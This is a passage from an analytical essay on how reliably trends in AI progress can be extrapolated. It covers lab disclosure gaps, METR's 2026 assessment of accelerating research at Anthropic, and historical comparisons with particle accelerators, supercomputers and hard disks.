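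Governments also influence access. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. A chart of release dates doesn't record withdrawals, so it can show a capability that nobody outside the company can currently use.

A lab's safety decisions can also lower a model's score. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model scores 80 percent on a hacking test instead of 90. If the previous model scored 30 percent, the decision removes a sixth of the measured gain. The 80 percent score is the right one for forecasting what users can do with the model, and the 90 percent score is the right one for forecasting what the developer knows how to build.

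### What missing data do to a fitted slope

Disclosure matters most for inputs such as compute, which outsiders can't measure directly. Epoch AI has had little data on closed models' training runs since early 2025, and its knowledge of the labs' total compute depends on whatever has become public. OpenAI has disclosed its data-centre capacity, so analysts can calculate a growth rate. An important estimate of Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its competitor. Epoch AI didn't know enough about Google DeepMind or Meta's lab to measure their compute growth.

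The models missing from the compute data are mostly new and closed, and many are probably among the largest, so the gaps can bias the fitted slope. If models were missing at random, the slope would still be right on average, though losing half of the points would make it about 40 percent more uncertain.

Suppose the true compute record grows fourfold a year and a forecaster has one data point a year for six years. In the last two years the closed labs stop disclosing compute, so the forecaster uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files. If these models use as much compute as closed ones did four months earlier, the last two points are 37 percent too low. The fitted growth rate falls from fourfold to 3.6-fold a year, even though every lab has scaled up exactly as before, and the forecast for the next five years falls from 1,024-fold growth to about 600-fold.

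### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, where they had an unusual chance to compare public data with a lab's own. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

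The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate depends on which models it includes.

| Evidence | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
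| AECI, Anthropic's models without the latest internal ones | About 1.7 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models with the latest internal ones | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR said an overall figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

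Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a level shock, in which progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the same rate as before. With the internal models included, the data look more like a slope shock, a change in the rate itself.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make later growth look like an acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

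According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the case it presents. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions leave the cause of the acceleration especially unclear. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, but Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is sustaining the faster pace. The cause matters to a forecaster because a self-reinforcing acceleration should continue or grow, whereas one that comes from a single better training method may fade. METR deserves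 some trust because it took no payment and had the right to say where redactions affected its findings, but outsiders largely cannot check its judgement.

The wording of a company's public statements can also mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same report that it had passed that factor. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who coded the August statement as "below 2" would have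 recorded a difference well within the margin of error.

More disclosure can make progress look slower. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares that data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a gap of about 20 months. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, though four months is a short period.

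The kind of work probably explains part of the gap. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover both tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues for some abilities. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

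### How far competition and open models correct the record

Competition limits how long a lab can keep a model to itself. If rivals' time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold while a lab holds a model back for six months. A lab that wants to stay ahead in public can't delay a release by longer than its lead. The short interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, as are the two releases on 5 February.

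But the same pressure makes labs more secretive, as Anthropic's reason for its redactions shows. Competition should therefore keep capability charts fairly current while making data on compute and methods scarcer. It may not even speed up releases if a lab gains more from using a model in its own research than from selling it.

Open-weight models provide a separate check on the measured trend, because anyone can test them and their developers can't withdraw them after release. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For comparison, METR had found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024.

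Open models' lag behind closed ones had widened slightly since October 2025. This is mild evidence against growing release delays at closed labs, because such delays would shrink the lag if open developers kept their pace. The check isn't fully independent, because open developers may learn from closed models' outputs, and a late closed release would then slow them down too. Open developers can also deliberately hold down a model's score, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. If every closed lab stopped releasing models and open developers kept going at the same speed, the public frontier would stop advancing for only about four months.

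## What happened in other technologies built by a few organisations

If concentration makes trends unreliable, technologies with few builders should have broken their trends more often than others. Farmer and Lafond tested how well trends hold in general, which gives a benchmark for particle accelerators, supercomputers and hard disks, where a few governments or companies made the decisions.

### How fast forecast errors grow

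Let *K* be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's equation, and suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *t* years ahead. New shocks keep arriving, which adds *K*²*t* to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also a little off, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so it adds *K*²*t*²/*m*. In total,

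variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

With five years of data, a forecast five years ahead typically misses by about 3.2 times *K*, and one ten years ahead by 5.5 times *K*.

Farmer and Lafond also tested this formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates. For each technology, they took six consecutive yearly costs, estimated the drift from the five changes between them, and forecast the cost in every later year they had data for, up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process, which gave them 6,391 forecasts.

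The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks were correlated, so one better-than-expected year tends to follow another. With the correlation that best fits the data, the typical five-year error rises to about 4 times *K*. For the five labs' total compute, with noise of 14 percent a year, a forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8 after five years. This error is larger than independent shocks would produce, but still small compared with 1,000-fold growth.

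In the same test, Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 years, about as much as expected if each technology's drift had stayed constant. This suggests that slope shocks were infrequent, because if growth rates had changed often, using older data would have made the forecasts worse. At long horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

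They also found, less encouragingly for AI forecasters, that technologies that improve faster are noisier, with noise of roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. For a technology that fits this relationship, a five-year forecast from five years of data typically gets the date wrong by more than two years, however fast the technology improves. The argument that fast growth hides shocks assumes that noise stays the same when growth speeds up, but among these technologies faster growth comes with more noise.

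Extending the rule to fourfold yearly growth would give noise of over 100 percent a year. OpenAI's data-centre capacity and the hyperscalers' spending have been far steadier. AI's inputs may be unusually regular, or a rule about unit costs may not apply to quantities that companies choose to buy.

### Sorting technologies by concentration

Farmer and Lafond grouped their technologies by sector, such as chemistry or energy, not by the number of producers. Their main test also couldn't have shown that concentrated industries are noisier, because they divided each error by that technology's own noise before pooling the results.

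A better test would measure each industry's concentration, using the Herfindahl index, at each forecast date. If concentration adds level shocks, concentrated industries should be noisier than their drift predicts. If it adds slope shocks, their forecast errors should also grow faster with the horizon than the formula predicts. The published estimates allow a rough check of the noise.

| Technology | Drift of log cost per year | Noise | Noise predicted from drift |
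|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| DRAM memory chips | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Very few companies make hard disks and memory chips today, and neither series is much noisier than expected from its drift. But five technologies are too few to settle the question, and both industries had more producers in earlier decades.

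The choice of technologies also matters. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including American nuclear power, whose cost rose. A sceptic would want to include nuclear power because its plants are huge projects with few builders, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out.

Forecasters can also predict costs from cumulative production instead of the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 products and found it about as accurate as using the date, mainly because cumulative production grows exponentially for most products. The two methods would give different forecasts if a few dominant firms suddenly cut production, but data from such steady growth offer little evidence about which forecast would be right.

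### Sixty years on the Livingston plot

Particle accelerators are the closest example of a technology with a long-running frontier trend and very few builders. In 1954 the physicist M. Stanley Livingston published a graph of the highest energy that accelerators had reached. According to Symmetry's *Livingston plot*, he noted that new machines raised the record tenfold every six years. Physicists kept adding to the graph. *High Energy Colliders*, a 1997 review, found growth of about 33-fold per decade over six decades, or tenfold every six and a half years.

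The graph's unit exaggerates how quickly collision energy grew. Early accelerators fired a beam at a stationary target, whereas colliders smash two beams together. To compare them, physicists plot each collider at the beam energy that a stationary-target machine would need to produce the same collision. That equivalent energy rises with the square of the collision energy, so a tenfold increase on the graph is about a 3.2-fold increase in collision energy. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory, was designed for 14 TeV (trillion electronvolt) collisions but appears on the graph at nearly 100,000 TeV.

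Collision energy therefore grew about tenfold every 12 or 13 years. This agrees with *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* (Tigner, 2001), which put the growth at almost 100-fold every 25 years.

Growth also had no large upward jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found no machine that delivered more than ten years of progress at once on any of three measures of performance. A handful of laboratories thus produced a nearly straight trend for about sixty years, through several changes of technology, which is evidence that a smooth trend does not require many organisations.

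*Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) dates the drastic slowdown in the growth of collision energy to the early 1990s. *High Energy Colliders* still projected that the LHC would arrive by 2005, which would have continued the earlier trend almost exactly. But the LHC produced its first high-energy collisions in 2010 and didn't come close to its design energy until 2015, and nobody has built a more powerful collider since. Extending the earlier trend to 2026 gives a collision energy of about 550 TeV, roughly 40 times what the LHC can reach.

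Tigner blamed money first. Over 40 years the energy record had risen almost 2,000-fold while the cost per unit of energy had fallen only tenfold, so a new machine cost about 200 times as much. He argued that physics was not the obstacle, because the electricity that proton accelerators need becomes a serious limit only at hundreds of TeV, and the most powerful accelerator when he wrote, the Tevatron near Chicago, reached 1 TeV per beam.

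Those figures are in nominal dollars. Tigner estimated that prices rose tenfold over the period, so the real cost of a machine rose about 20-fold. That was still enough to move the decision to buy one from laboratories to a national legislature. He thought Congress might well have let the largest American project go ahead if it had cost about a billion dollars.

### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be a ring 53 miles around in Texas. According to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*, the Department of Energy estimated its cost at $4.4 billion in 1987. By 1993 the estimate was $11.5 billion. The House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cancel the project in 1991, by 251 votes to 165, but voted 283 to 143 to stop it in October 1993, by which time it had cost about $2 billion.

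*Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published within days of the decision to cancel the collider, lists several causes besides the growing cost. Congress was under heavy pressure to cut the deficit, other countries had contributed little, and the project's managers couldn't track its spending properly. Hardly anyone argued that the science was bad. Of the 113 first-term representatives who voted, 81 opposed the collider. Congress kept funding the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places.

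This could be read as a clear example of a single decision breaking a trend. The Super Collider would have reached 40 TeV, nearly three times the energy of the LHC. The trend line in *High Energy Colliders* reaches that energy in about 2011, so finishing the machine in the early 2000s would have put the record several years ahead of trend.

But the vote cancelled only one machine. It can't explain why the energy record has hardly risen in the past decade, or why nobody has built anything on the scale of the Super Collider in the 33 years since. Even if the Super Collider were running, its energy would now be about a fourteenth of the level on the old trend line. European governments made their own decisions, and they didn't keep to the trend either.

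Rising cost explains more. *Crystal Ball* (2015) estimated that the whole world could afford a collider costing at most about $10 billion, assuming physicists can spend no more than a third of their budget on building it over about a decade. That implies a worldwide budget of about $3 billion a year. Richter, one of the pioneers of colliders, feared in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) that the field would become too expensive to fund. He thought the next proposed electron machine was affordable, but that its successor would not be unless someone found a much cheaper technology.

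The cancellation was therefore mostly a level shock. The drop from 40 to 14 TeV set the record back by about six years of growth at the old pace. The cost problem was a slope shock that would probably have happened anyway. It also helped cause the cancellation, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

A forecaster could have predicted the slope shock, though not the date of the vote. Tigner quotes a 1980 report to the Department of Energy that urged physicists to redouble their efforts to cut costs. Advanced accelerator research then received about 1 percent of US high-energy physics funding, and still little more than 3 percent two decades later. By contrast, *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* sketched in 2000 how colliders could stay near the line up to 1,000 TeV if physicists had enough money, a condition the energy curve contained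 no information about.

### How far AI resembles accelerators

Frontier AI also has few builders and increasingly expensive machines, but its growth depends more on higher spending than that of particle accelerators did. Larger budgets, adjusted for inflation, accounted for about 40 percent of the growth in accelerator energy on a logarithmic scale. For AI training runs, the growth rates of cost and compute imply a share of 54 to 63 percent. Training costs are growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would rise 20-fold in about three and a half years, an increase that took 40 years for accelerators.

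Colliders differ from frontier AI mainly in who pays for them. A collider earns no revenue, so its builders can spend only what governments give them, and a better collider doesn't bring in a larger budget. AI companies sell their product, so if better models bring in more revenue, the limit on the companies' spending rises along with the cost of building the models.

That protection is incomplete, because OpenAI's customers will probably pay for less than half of its spending in 2026, and investors cover most of the rest. Investors, like Congress, can refuse the next, larger request for money. However, they expect a financial return, and a lab can turn to many of them, whereas the Super Collider had one main funder.

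AI would also keep more of its growth if budgets stopped rising. Chips keep getting more cost-effective, so a lab with a constant budget could still increase its compute about 1.3-fold a year. That would be a severe slowdown, but less severe than the near-standstill in particle accelerators.

### Supercomputers as a record and as a total

For supercomputers, unlike for accelerators, the same source tracks both the record and the total, so the two can be compared. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known computers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of equations in a test called Linpack. The table gives average yearly growth, calculated from values in *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) and, for November 2026, in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

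| Series | June 1993 to June 2018 | June 2018 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest computer | 1.79× | 1.41× |
| Sum of all 500 | 1.74× | 1.39× |
| 500th computer | 1.77× | 1.18× |

Over 25 years, the record and the total for 500 computers grew at almost the same rate, and afterwards both slowed by almost the same amount. Using the total instead of the record therefore gave no protection against a shock to the growth rate.

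The record rose less smoothly from year to year. Only 18 machines held first place in the first 51 lists, and The Next Platform, a news site on high-end computing, calls the series a stairstep. China's Tianhe-2 led with 33.9 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) from 2013 until 2016, when another Chinese machine reached 93, an increase by a factor of 2.7. The American machine Summit raised the record to 122 in 2018, a factor of only 1.3.

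The total for the 500 computers grew less steadily than one might expect. Figures from The Next Platform, eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*, eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* and the recent lists give its growth for seven separate years since 2013. Growth ranged from 19 percent in the year to June 2023 to 63 percent in the year to June 2018, with a standard deviation of about 12 percent on a logarithmic scale. This standard deviation is more than a third of the average growth rate, whereas the noise in the five-lab example is a tenth of the drift.

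Gabaix's argument about large firms explains the recent growth in supercomputing well. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the ten fastest machines had 53 percent of the list's total computing power in June 2026. The effective number of machines on the list was between 21 and 26, or about 13 or 14 if we count the US Department of Energy's three giant computers as one decision-maker. Total computing power grew by 25 percent in the six months to June. One new Chinese computer, LineShine, supplied 59 percent of that increase, and without it the total would have grown by 10 percent.

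The concentration also hid a slowdown. According to eWeek, the speed of the 500th computer grew by 90 percent a year until 2008 and by only about 55 percent a year after that. But The Register (2014) quotes the list's compilers as saying that very large new systems made up for this in the list's total speed until June 2013. For about five years, the total gave too favourable a picture of most computers on the list because a few governments were buying enormous machines. AI forecasters who watch only a total could miss a similar slowdown.

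Nobody has established why growth slowed. Feldman (2017) suspected in *TOP500 Meanderings* that Moore's law was running out and that electricity had become too expensive. Owners were also keeping their machines about twice as long as before. Strohmaier found that the slowdown coincided with greater concentration at the top, but the concentration may well be a result of the slowdown rather than its cause. If chips improve slowly, ordinary owners have little reason to upgrade, and the few governments that still want more speed pull ahead.

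Extrapolation worked well again after the break. In June 2018, a forecaster using the 25-year trend would have predicted a total of about 127 exaflops by November 2026, 6.5 times the actual 19.6. A forecaster using only the growth since November 2013 would have predicted about 22 exaflops, 10 percent too high. The same method predicts 1.3 exaflops for the fastest computer, while LineShine reached 2.2. This is only one comparison, but it fits the view that a concentrated total can follow a usable trend even though the record is much harder to forecast.

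### What the supercomputer list leaves out

Some of the unevenness arises because not all owners disclose their results. The Next Platform (2025) notes that China's national laboratories and an important American centre don't submit theirs. Owners can therefore change the published record by choosing whether to submit.

The latest slowdown seems to come largely from machines that never reach the list. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever, and the total grew by just 4.4 percent in six months, while sales of AI chips grew far faster. 翁 reports that the organisers think growth has moved to AI clusters, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) likewise describes AI data centres as absorbing new hardware. A forecaster who used the list to measure the world's computing power would now see very little growth during a boom.

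Governments own most of the largest supercomputers and use them for research or weapons work, so the machines don't bring in revenue to fund their successors. The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* attributes part of the unevenness in supercomputer growth to a buying cycle of about three years. AI companies buy continuously and can pay for some of their growth from sales, so their total computing power should grow more steadily. But supercomputers and AI depend on many of the same chip suppliers, so slower chip progress would affect both.

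### Hard disks after the Thai floods

The hard-disk industry is a commercial example. By 2011 only a handful of makers remained. That October, floods in Thailand, which had been making roughly 40 percent of the world's disks, shut down Western Digital's factories there and several parts suppliers. Worldwide shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year. Shops soon charged about twice as much for some models, and many prices took more than a year to fall back to their earlier level.

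Disk prices that had returned to their pre-flood level were still above the trend. At Farmer and Lafond's long-run rate, disks get 44 percent cheaper every year, so a price that takes a year to return to its earlier level is a full year behind. Customers compared prices with those before the flood, so the damage was worse than it looked to them.

A year with no improvement was not extraordinary for this industry, though. It missed the trend by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, less than twice the usual yearly noise of 0.32. A forecaster whose error bars reflected that noise would have allowed for a year that bad without considering floods. Some of the delay may also have had causes other than the floods. Engineers were finding it harder to fit more data onto a disk, and the largest makers were buying up their rivals, which reduced the pressure to cut prices.

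Like the hard disk industry, AI has paying customers and a critical stage of production in one small area. A disruption at TSMC equivalent to the 2011 floods in Thailand could be much worse, because TSMC's share of leading-edge chip production is more than twice Thailand's share of hard disk production. Western Digital restarted some production within two months of the floods, but a new leading-edge chip factory takes years to build.

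If AI chip sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 40 percent of output would put sales about seven months behind their trend, and losing TSMC's 90 percent would put them two and a half years behind. Customers' willingness to pay would help finance rebuilding, as it did for disks, but it wouldn't replace the missing chips in the meantime.
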